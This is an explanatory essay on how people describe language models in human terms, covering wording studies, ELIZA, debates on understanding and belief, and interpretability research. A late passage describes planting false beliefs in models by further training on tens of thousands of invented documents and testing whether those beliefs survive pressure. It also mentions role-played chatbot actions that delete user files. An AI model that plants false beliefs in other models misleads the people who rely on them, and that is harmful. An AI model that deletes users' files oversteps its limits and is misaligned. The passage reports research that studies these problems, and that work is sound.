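# Anthropomorphising language models: how human-centred wording affects users, courts and policymakers

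## What does it mean to anthropomorphise a language model?

To anthropomorphise something is to attribute human traits, mental states or feelings to it when it is not human. People have long done this with pets, weather and cars, and they now do it with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They usually do it in unremarkable sentences, such as "The chatbot understood my question but didn't know the answer, so it decided to make one up."

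Four expressions in that sentence attribute a mind to the program. "Understood" implies that it grasped meaning, "didn't know" that it knows other things, and "decided" that it considered options and chose one. "Make one up" implies the most, because a person who makes up an answer knows they have no grounds for it. A plainer report would be "The chatbot's reply was on topic, and false." Anyone could check that with the transcript and a reference book. The original also makes claims about what happened inside the program, and judging those requires a rough idea of what does happen there.

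### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The program takes the user's question as a string of tokens and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" might get 0.95, "a" 0.01 and "purple" almost nothing. The program picks one token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the string. It repeats these steps until it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer. Chatbots that "reason" before answering run the same loop but produce intermediate text first. Those that search the web add the search results to the string.

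The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Engineers first run the model on an enormous body of text and, at each point, compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and "Paris" came next, the error is about 0.05; if the next token had a probability of 0.01, the error is about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later, the developers adjust the weights in the same way using other targets, such as example answers that people wrote, replies that raters preferred, or solutions that pass an automatic check.

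After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. A chatbot that "remembers" last week's conversation usually does so because the software around it has added notes from that conversation to the input. This matters for later disputes over "learns", which people use both for the adjustment of weights and for what happens in a chat. The dispute over "understands" is harder, because although the word doesn't appear in the description above, it wouldn't appear in a description of neurons firing either.

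### Wording, output and belief

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines anthropomorphism as interpreting a system as having human-like understanding, concern or autonomy, whether or not it has them. On this definition, an anthropomorphic sentence can still be true.

Much of the debate does not distinguish between human-centred wording, humanlike output and users' beliefs. Human-centred wording is text that describes a system in words normally kept for people, as when a newspaper reports that "the chatbot apologised". A chatbot produces humanlike output when it prints "I'm sorry, you're right". A user who concludes that the chatbot regrets its mistake has formed a belief. A journalist is responsible for the newspaper's wording and a company for the chatbot's apology, while the user's belief may result from either of them, or from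 neither.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, separate anthropomorphization "by description" from anthropomorphization "by design". Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, draw a further distinction between a robot's humanlike features and the human qualities people attribute to it. They give the example of a robot with eyes that moves away when a person approaches. One onlooker may think the robot is frightened, another may think it is polite, and the engineer who fitted the eyes may attribute no human qualities to it. Phillips and de Visser complain that researchers use "humanlike" and "anthropomorphic" interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell whether a robot's features or people's attributions produce the effects measured in experiments. They accept that the two influence each other over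 time, as a feature prompts an attribution and the robot's later behaviour strengthens or weakens it.

Language models require the same care in distinguishing how a system behaves from how people describe it. An experiment in which people trust a chatbot more when it has a warm voice is evidence about humanlike output, but it provides little evidence about whether a reporter should write that a chatbot "thinks".

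### Four kinds of human-centred wording

Inie and colleagues sort human-centred wording into four categories, drawn from earlier criticism and from FrameNet, a database that groups English words by the kind of situation they describe. They then tested whether such wording affects trust and found no overall effect. The experiment used short advertisements for imaginary products, each written in a human-centred and a neutral version, and these pairs show the categories more clearly than definitions do.

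| Category | Imaginary product | Human-centred version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of a cognizer (something that perceives, thinks or knows) | Language tutor | "understands both speech and text" | "processes both speech and text" |
| Agency | Restaurant recommender | "collects data about your dining experiences" | "is programmed to collect data about your dining experiences" |
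| Biological metaphors | Information system for juries | "digital neurons digest all data" | "algorithms process all data" |
| Properties of a communicator | Language tutor | "tells you about the accuracy and complexity of your speech" | "indicates the accuracy and complexity of your speech" |

The categories overlap, as Inie and colleagues acknowledge. A program that "decides", for example, is both thinking and acting. In the agency pairs, the neutral versions bring back the people involved. "Is programmed to" implies that somebody did the programming. In another pair, a stock-picking app that "identifies promising stocks" becomes one "which you can use to identify promising stocks", which brings back the user. Agentive framing is writing that makes the AI system the grammatical subject of an action and leaves out the people behind it, and most of the argument about blame depends on this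 framing.

Freire and colleagues argue that in the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" gives its subject the role of a speaker, and readers may then take that speaker to have intentions. They add that the grammar might only strengthen anthropomorphism rather than properly cause it. This caution seems right, because people say that kettles boil water and washing machines spin clothes without thinking that these machines have intentions. Inie and colleagues try to address this problem by requiring the verb to imply some intention or independence. However, two of their own examples, "collect" and "monitor", hardly meet that requirement, since people also say that a rain gauge collects water and a smoke alarm monitors the air.

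Neutral wording is hard to find. Inie and colleagues replaced "machine learning" with "machine conditioning", but "conditioning" is a term from the psychology of animals and people. They also replaced "neural network", the standard technical name, with "weighted network", which few engineers would use.

### Why people do it

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) propose three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise more on some occasions than on others. "Elicited agent knowledge" is what a person already knows about human beings, which comes to mind when an object has a cue that prompts it. Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, an account of Epley's research for general readers, gives eyes and a voice as examples of such cues. "Effectance motivation" is the wish to explain and predict what a thing will do. "Sociality motivation" is the wish for company.

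Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo wrote long before chatbots became fluent, but all three factors in their theory apply to chatbots. Until recently only people could hold a varied conversation, so conversation is a very strong cue to think of a human. Nobody can predict a chatbot's next reply by inspecting its billions of weights, so a user who wants to predict it has little to rely on except human psychology. A chatbot is also available to lonely people at any hour. The theory also implies that the same sentence from the same program will affect people differently, which is a reason to distrust sweeping claims about what "the public" takes a word to mean.

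People anthropomorphise with very little prompting. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment by Heider and Simmel in which participants watched moving triangles and circles and described pursuit, fear and escape. One explanation for this tendency, from the psychologist Justin Barrett, is that mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator is less dangerous than failing to notice a real one. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind text that resembles what minds produce. The term is an analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They suggest that people may perceive a mind even when they know a computer produced the text.

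Mental words can also be useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. In his example, as Freire and colleagues retell it, an opponent who reasons that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen will predict its next move far more easily than one who tries to trace its circuits. Freire and colleagues read the stance as a practical strategy that doesn't depend on what the program really is. It also works fairly well for chatbots, but it fails where a chatbot departs from what a sensible person would do. For example, a lawyer who cites a case has normally seen it somewhere, whereas a language model can generate a well-formed citation to a case that does not exist.

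Psychologists who study mind perception often sort the capacities that people attribute to things into agency, such as planning, self-control and communication, and experience, such as pain, pleasure and hunger. ("Agency" here means a capacity, not the grammatical category that Inie and colleagues use.) A person may believe that a chatbot plans a great deal but feels nothing. Inie and colleagues put thinking and experiencing together under "cognizer", which suits advertisements for shopping apps but would obscure an important distinction in a study of moral concern. People may be inclined to blame a system if they believe it plans, but wanting to protect it more plausibly depends on believing that it can suffer.

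### ELIZA and "wishful mnemonics"

Anthropomorphism of computer programs predates language models. *ELIZA* (1966), by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, described a program that conversed through a typewriter and whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA scanned each typed sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the keyword it ranked highest. One rule matched sentences in which "you" was followed later by "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", it took the word between them, "hate", and inserted it into a stock reply to print "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would have done the same with any other verb. When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

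Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview for ELIZA because a psychiatrist can seem to know nothing about a subject without the patient finding it odd. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The patient credits the psychiatrist with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". The term "ELIZA effect" now means reading more understanding into a program than its mechanism justifies.

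The most commonly cited supporting anecdote comes from *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967). Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program and knew that it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as evidence of how strong the illusion was. This is only one anecdote, and she may simply not have wanted her employer to watch her type about private matters, whatever she thought of the software. Her request shows that the output drew her in, but we can only guess what she believed about the program.

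ELIZA's fame has also led people to misunderstand its purpose. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum never meant to build a chatbot and wanted a platform for research into how people interpret and misinterpret what they read in conversation with a machine. If so, the ELIZA effect was close to what he had set out to study. Weizenbaum expected a program to stop seeming magical once readers saw its rules, and ELIZA does. Nobody wrote down a language model's rules, so nobody can explain one in the same way in a few pages.

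Ten years after ELIZA, the computer scientist Drew McDermott made the same complaint about his own colleagues in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). AI researchers were naming parts of their programs after the mental abilities they hoped those parts would have. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who labels the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", he wrote, "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (reprinted in Mitchell, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021). His remedy was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implements some part of understanding. If so, the original name would be justified.

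Mitchell finds the same habit decades later, in an IBM executive's claim that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds and in a DeepMind researcher's remark that the Go-playing program AlphaGo "thought" it would win. Mitchell accepts that such phrases may be shorthand among specialists but argues that they can mislead the public and shape how the specialists themselves think. Mitchell also objects to "learning", because a person who has learned something can use it in new settings and machines often could not. This objection is weaker now that language models apply what they gained in training to a far wider range of tasks than the systems Mitchell had in view, so the case against "learns" needs a different basis.

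### What critics fear

McDermott worried mainly about researchers fooling themselves. Present-day critics worry about everyone else, and their fears come down to four harms.

The most direct concern is inflated expectations. Inie and colleagues collect warnings that human-centred wording leads people to trust a system too much and to rely on it where they should not, such as in medical diagnosis. They also describe how people who see a system recognise patterns well assume it will be equally good at ethical judgement. Another concern is misplaced blame. A phrase like "the algorithm rejected the claim" could direct anger at the software instead of the insurer that bought and deployed it.

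Another fear is that human-centred wording could skew the legal reasoning of judges and jurors, whose conclusions bind others. A judge who accepts that a model "learns" from books as a student does may be more sympathetic to the company that copied the books, and a juror who hears that a program "decided" something may wrongly look for a guilty mind in the program. The most remote of the four fears is that systems will gain unwarranted rights. If enough people speak of a system as wanting and feeling, legislators or courts might come to treat it as having interests and grant it protection or legal standing. Calling such rights "unwarranted" assumes that the system has no such interests, which is a claim about the system and not about the wording.

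Freire and colleagues list twenty-one concerns, including emotional attachment to companion chatbots. This attachment stems more from what the chatbots write and how companies design them than from the verbs other people use to describe them.

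## How common is human-centred wording, and who writes it?

These harms would all be minor if human-centred wording were rare. Estimates of how common it is range from about 2% of sentences to 88% of news articles, mainly because researchers counted different things.

### Measuring it with pronouns

English speakers normally call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, turned this habit into an automatic measure of how far a sentence treats a system as human. The method has four steps:

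1. Find a sentence that mentions the system and replace the system's name with a blank.
2. Run a masked language model, which is a program trained to fill blanks in text, and read off the probability of each pronoun in the blank.
3. Add up the probabilities of the human pronouns ("he", "she", "her", "him") and, separately, those of the non-human ones ("it", "its").
4. Divide the human total, H, by the non-human total, N, and take the natural logarithm, so that the score is A = ln(H / N).

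One of the paper's examples is "The machine learning model will start to become aware of the visual world." With the name masked, it becomes "____ will start to become aware of the visual world." Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probabilities are 0.20 for "he", 0.10 for "she" and 0.10 for "it". Then H is 0.30 and N is 0.10, so a human pronoun is three times as likely as a non-human one, and the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. For "We trained ____ on the dataset", invented probabilities of 0.01 for "him" and 0.40 for "it" would give a score of about −3.7. A score of zero means the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely. A text's score is the average over its sentences.

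Cheng and colleagues measured human-centred wording in the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023, and in 55,000 computational linguistics abstracts. They also scored the headlines and opening lines of about 14,000 news articles that cited papers in the larger set. Scores rose over time in both sets of abstracts but showed no significant rise in the headlines. Text about language models scored higher than text about other software, and headlines scored higher than abstracts.

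Although average scores rose, they started far below zero, and the typical sentence treated the system as a thing. In a random sample of sentences, the average score was −3.28, which corresponds to "it" being about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she". *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of how people discuss language models in health, found a similar pattern in news, YouTube, TikTok, Reddit and press material about research, with the middle half of the scores below zero in every channel. The press material about research scored lowest, while TikTok and Reddit had the widest range. These scores are noisy. For example, "arrive" was among the verbs with the highest scores, even though it is also used for objects such as parcels.

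Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, made the measure easier to interpret by counting an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scored above zero. Among computer science abstracts that mentioned a "system", "network" or "model", the anthropomorphic share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among abstracts about language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. Within computational linguistics, papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems had the highest shares.

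I would trust these trends more than the levels.

In the same paper, the share for computational linguistics is 11% in 2022, although that field had the highest scores of the ten largest fields in the earlier study. Writing habits can't have changed enough in a few weeks to explain a rise from 11% to 34%, so part of the gap probably comes from how Ibrahim and Cheng processed the two sets of abstracts.

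AnthroScore also misses many cases. Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025), in *AnthroSet*, tested it on 600 sentences that they had picked and labelled by hand. The software masks the whole noun phrase, so it hides "conscious" in "conscious AI systems" and "cognitive abilities" in "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities". It caught fewer than 2% of the sentences with possessive phrases like the second example. It does better with verbs, but it can also count too many of them. "Learn" is one of the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences, yet when Cheng and colleagues labelled sentences themselves, they did not count "learn" where it meant finding patterns in data.

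### Counting it by hand

In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025), three students labelled 601 abstracts from a 2022 computational linguistics conference and 49 news articles from the BBC, the New York Times and the Register. A senior academic settled their disagreements. Of 4,340 sentences that made a claim, 77.0% had no human-centred wording, 19.3% were labelled "ambiguous" and 3.7% were labelled "explicit".

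*Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer* (2025), by the same group, defines ambiguous wording as language that describes the model correctly but that a non-expert could take to imply human capabilities. By that definition, most of the human-centred sentences in the collection were accurate. The words that best predicted a human-centred label were "learn" and "achieve", and a sentence like "the model achieves high accuracy" is unlikely to have persuaded anyone that a program has a mind. The paper defines explicit wording as language that "erroneously" claims human capabilities, and its examples include "understands" and "knows". Anyone who thinks that a language model understands some things would have to reject that label, so the 3.7% figure depends on a philosophical position as well as on a reading of the texts.

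At least one human-centred sentence appeared in 88% of the news articles and 64% of the abstracts. (The paper's summary gives 74% for abstracts, but its table adds up to 64%.) The news figure is higher mainly because the articles are longer, with about 15 claims each, compared with about six in an abstract. The share of individual sentences that were human-centred was much lower and nearly equal, at 24% for news and 23% for abstracts. News and abstracts differed more in the explicit category, which made up 7.3% of claims in the news and 2.9% in the abstracts.

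### What the news studies found

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who teach English at Iowa State University, worked with two colleagues to search more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for "AI" or "ChatGPT" paired with mental verbs such as "needs", "learns", "means" and "understands". The pairings were uncommon, and many, such as "AI needs a lot of electricity", did not imply that AI has a mind. Mackiewicz and Aune had expected human-centred wording to be widespread in the news, and Aune told Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, that the result was "the exact opposite of what I was expecting". The search covered only two names and one class of verb, so it would have missed wording such as "the chatbot lied".

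In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) also found little human-centred wording. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and used software to label the role that "AI" played in each sentence. The share of sentences that cast "AI" as something that thinks, perceives, feels or speaks fell from 3.22% before the launch to 2.33% after it.

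Although the wording appeared in a slightly smaller share of sentences in AI news, the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011 because the sites published over six times as many articles about AI. An ordinary reader therefore met far more of it. A fad for image generators had also inflated the earlier figure. More than a fifth of the sentences from before the launch followed the formula "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50, 60, and 70." After the launch, phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became more common. The count left out sentences in which the speaker was "ChatGPT", so it probably missed much of the new wording.

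A larger and more recent study gives higher figures. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) found that 45.5% of news articles centred on language models presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8% did so in explicitly mental terms.

### Why the counts disagree

| Study | Texts | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
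| Ibrahim and Cheng | Computer science abstracts, 2023–24 | One sentence where a human pronoun is likelier than "it" | 34% of abstracts, rising to 40% |
| Shardlow and colleagues | 601 abstracts | Readers' judgement, including ambiguous cases | 64% of abstracts, 23% of claims |
| Shardlow and colleagues | 49 news articles | The same | 88% of articles, 24% of claims |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 49,120 news sentences about AI | "AI" as thinker, perceiver, feeler or speaker | 3.2% of sentences, falling to 2.3% |
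| Nguyen and Wischnewski | News articles centred on language models | Technology presented as an agent | 45.5% of articles |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | The same | Agent described in mental terms | 8.8% of articles |

Counting by document gives far higher figures than counting by sentence, and the definition of human-centred wording matters at least as much. Nguyen and Wischnewski's figure drops by four-fifths if an article must present the system as having a mind, not merely as an agent. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a broad definition. It treats "make predictions" as human-centred when a recommender system is the subject, and in its neutral version companies use the system to make predictions. A count based on this definition would include much wording that presents the system as an agent but that a search for mental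 verbs misses.

Readers also disagree about individual sentences. Two people who classified samples from Ryazanov and colleagues' collection agreed on only 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. The annotator trained in computer science tended to see no human-centred wording, or only an established technical term, where the annotator trained in social science saw something stronger. Lonke and colleagues' annotators agreed well on clear cases but poorly once borderline ones were included. There is probably no single true rate of human-centred wording, because a sentence that engineers read as a dead metaphor can still suggest human qualities to other readers.

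Some research that people cite in this debate studies the text that AI systems produce. DeVrio, Cheng and Egede (2025), for example, classify humanlike expressions in that text in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*. Their taxonomy does not show how often journalists or scientists use human-centred wording, and Lonke and colleagues had to adapt it before applying it to text that people write about AI.

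### Where the words come from

Many of the words in these counts are technical terms that predate chatbots. "Learning" is the most common. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, made "machine learning" familiar in 1959 with a paper on a program that improved at checkers. Under the usual definition, from a 1997 textbook by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, a program learns from experience if its performance at some task, by some stated measure, improves with that experience. A language model in training meets this definition, which does not require comprehension. The task is predicting the next token, the measure is the prediction error, and the experience is the training text.

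"Agent" has an even less demanding technical meaning. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, first published in 1995, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which includes a thermostat. Companies now use "AI agent" more narrowly, for a language model that software runs repeatedly, with access to tools such as a web browser, until a task is finished. In everyday English, an agent is often a person who acts for someone else and owes them loyalty, such as an estate agent or a lawyer, but neither technical sense includes that duty.

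Engineers sometimes had a plainer alternative to a human-centred word, such as "store" for "memory". Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the 1830s, called the part that held numbers the "store". John von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC, an early electronic computer, called the equivalent part the "memory" and compared the machine's components to neurons. "Memory" became the usual term, and in a chatbot's settings menu it now also means the chatbot's saved notes.

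"Thinking" moved from research to products much faster. Researchers found in 2022 that language models did better on multi-step problems when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps, and they called this "chain-of-thought" prompting. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced its o1 models as systems that spend more time thinking before they respond, and that December Google put the word in a product name, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The label refers to the intermediate text the models write, which "drafting" would have described without implying anything about a mind.

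Journalists add human-centred wording of their own. Ryazanov and colleagues list several sources of the wording they found in the news: inherited technical terms, convenient shorthand for what a system does, stylistic choices meant to attract readers, reporting on products with social functions such as AI companions, and sincere belief that the technology thinks or feels. They suspect that much of the wording comes from the research papers and company press releases that news reports draw on.

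### Is it marketing?

Critics often treat human-centred wording as a sales technique. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* objects to "understand", "reasoning" and "chain of thought", and links them to McDermott's wishful mnemonics. *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2024), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, accepts that readers are used to inherited terms such as "machine learning", but argues that developers go well beyond these and rarely warn outsiders that the language is contentious.

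The timing suggests that marketing is not the main explanation. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra complained in 1985 that anthropomorphism in computing was "so pervasive that many of my colleagues don't realize how pernicious it is". In computational linguistics, the rise that Cheng and colleagues measured began years before ChatGPT and coincided with the spread of neural networks. These were already described with words such as "learning", "attention" and "memory", which authors who adopt the method more or less have to use.

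Shardlow and colleagues' word lists offer some support to both sides. The word most closely tied to explicit wording was "student", from the technical term "student model", a small model trained to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The names of commercial products ranked close behind, as one would expect if companies and their press coverage use the strongest language. However, the lists are weak evidence, because they are based on only 160 explicit sentences and "Then" also ranks near the top.

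Inherited terminology better explains most of the wording these studies counted. It doesn't justify product labels, though, because a company can choose any word for a button. None of the counts in the table covers company announcements separately, so their overall contribution is unknown. Technical and promotional uses have also never been fully separate. The term "artificial intelligence", for example, first appeared in a 1955 funding proposal to the Rockefeller Foundation for a summer workshop.

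## Are words such as "understands" and "believes" false of language models?

Critics who say that human-centred wording misleads people usually assume the wording is false. That assumption needs testing, because if a model does understand French, a company that says so has not inflated anyone's expectations.

Most of these words can be used to make two different claims. "The chatbot understands French" may mean that it can do what a French speaker does with a text, such as translate it or explain its jokes. Any French speaker can check this functional claim. It may also mean that the chatbot has a subjective experience of understanding French, as a person does when a difficult line suddenly makes sense, and there is no agreed way to check for that in a machine. People rarely say which claim they mean, so one person can deny the experience while another asserts the ability, and both will think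 they disagree.

### Arguments that the words are false

The best-known argument that such words are false of language models is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined sitting in a closed room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper covered with Chinese characters, which he cannot read. He uses the rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, yet Searle doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program also just follows rules about symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

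Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that Searle, the rulebook and the paper together understand Chinese, much as a brain understands although no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, so that the whole system would be inside his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about whether that answer works, and about whether understanding consists in what a system can do or needs something more. Searle thought it needed more. Freire and colleagues explain that he treated consciousness as a biological phenomenon that depends on physical mechanisms with the right causal powers. Searle's thought experiment assumes that the program performs flawlessly, so no test score could refute it.

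The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a different argument in 2020, that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between linguistic expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

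This argument combines a definition with a prediction that imitation will break down when a situation calls for more than familiar patterns. The prediction has held up poorly. Chatbots give sensible advice about bears, because people have written far more about bears than two islanders would. In 2026 AI systems also solved major open problems in mathematics, which had no existing answers to imitate. Earlier models' failures at arithmetic or simple logic are therefore no longer a good reason to deny that language models understand.

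None of this affects the definition, since a program could prove a theorem without intending to communicate anything. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* relies on the same idea, arguing that words have meaning only if the right kinds of intention lie behind them and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. It also accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs, so its conclusion gives users no reason to stop consulting a chatbot.

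Opponents reject the definition, and Freire and colleagues describe two alternatives. In distributional semantics, a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words, which a language model can learn from text. In conceptual role semantics, meaning depends on the inferences a concept supports, such as the inference from "dog" to "animal". Freire and colleagues doubt that this second theory fits what happens inside language models.

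Some experiments also suggest that a model trained only on form can learn more than form. Freire and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, who trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. Freire and colleagues warn that researchers can often decode information that a model does not use. The change in behaviour shows that the Othello model did use its representation, but Othello is much simpler than the world people talk about.

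### The character and the program

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, avoids choosing between "it understands" and "it doesn't". In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. He and two colleagues later proposed describing a chatbot's conversation as role-play. In this description, the program produces the lines of a character, usually a helpful assistant, and words such as "believes" describe the character.

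In a game of twenty questions, a person who says "I'm thinking of an object" has normally chosen one, but a chatbot can print the same sentence without having chosen anything. When the user gives up, the program generates an object that fits its earlier answers, such as a violin. If the user regenerates that reply, the program may name a different object. Within the fiction, the character the chatbot plays had a violin in mind all along, but the program had no violin stored anywhere unless it had written one down in its intermediate text.

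In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) defends the related view that talk about chatbots is a form of make-believe. On either view, "the chatbot is sorry" is like "Hamlet is sad", which audiences say without believing that the actor is sad.

The role-play account works well for feelings but less well for abilities. An actor can play a surgeon without being able to operate, but a program that plays a mathematician and produces a valid proof has done whatever work the proof required. Role-played actions can also have real effects, such as deleting a user's files. Shanahan has always been more concerned with describing these systems carefully than with denying their abilities. Shanahan (2025) notes that their patchy reasoning and fabrications are becoming less pronounced. As the systems improve, even users who know how they work find it harder not to feel that they are dealing with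 another mind.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The first section introduced Dennett's intentional stance as a practical way of predicting behaviour. Dennett also made the stronger claim that having beliefs is just being reliably predictable in this way. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) calls this family of views interpretationism. On these views, roughly, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. The system need not be conscious or store each belief in a particular component.

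Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a program. Someone who says that it "believes the tests are in the folder called *checks*" is predicting that it will open that folder, run what is inside and search elsewhere if the folder is empty. If such predictions keep succeeding, an interpretationist will say that the agent has the belief, while a follower of Searle will say that it only behaves as if it did, even if the two agree about everything the agent does.

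In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that let people set this dispute aside. A system quasi-believes a claim if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes the claim. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers defines only quasi-belief this way and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. For example, Congdon (2025) writes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Anthropic's model Claude seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare is important.

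One objection is that language models are too erratic to have quasi-beliefs, since rewording a question can change the answer. Chalmers replies that a consistent core is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none in some areas. A harder problem is that the term applies so easily. Even ELIZA's behaviour fits a simple quasi-desire to keep the patient talking. Quasi-belief therefore needs to come in degrees, depending on how much behaviour an attribution predicts that a simpler description would miss. People may also start to say "only a quasi-belief" as if Chalmers had shown that it was not a real belief.

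### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Interpretationists judge whether a system has beliefs by its behaviour, while other researchers look for internal states that function as beliefs. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can read and change.

They first need to decide what would count as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria:

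- **Accuracy:** the state should track the truth on matters where the model is well informed.
- **Coherence:** the state should treat related claims consistently, so that it does not mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity:** the state should represent truth in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model's outputs should depend on the state.

According to the paper, neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself. For example, many structures inside a model will be roughly coherent, and researchers can pick out the plausible candidates by their accuracy and use.

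Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give models false beliefs and then measured how deep those beliefs went. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The most successful method was to train a model further on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The researchers then set tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked which temperature the answers relied on. They also pressured the model by telling it that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and by having a second model argue with it over four turns.

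A model that had only been given the claim in its instructions often used it in these tasks but abandoned it under pressure. The models trained on documents usually kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. They did worse with claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. There is no simple answer to whether that model "believes" the law, or to whether a person believes a doctrine they recite sincerely while planning their life as if it were untrue.

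Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, say that by "believes" they mean "behaves as if it does". They also use a technique that translates activations from the middle of the model into words. When they gave an ordinary model a false statement, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the translations. In a model they had trained to accept such statements, those words appeared no more than they did for true ones. Researchers can therefore measure whether a model internally registers a statement as false separately from whether it acts on that statement, so "the model believes it" can mean more than that the model printed it.

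### Looking for emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something similar for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt the emotion but the word never appeared. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a "vector", a pattern of activity associated with that emotion.

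The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user claimed to have taken the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the researchers raised the stated dose from safe to dangerous, leaving the rest of the message almost unchanged.

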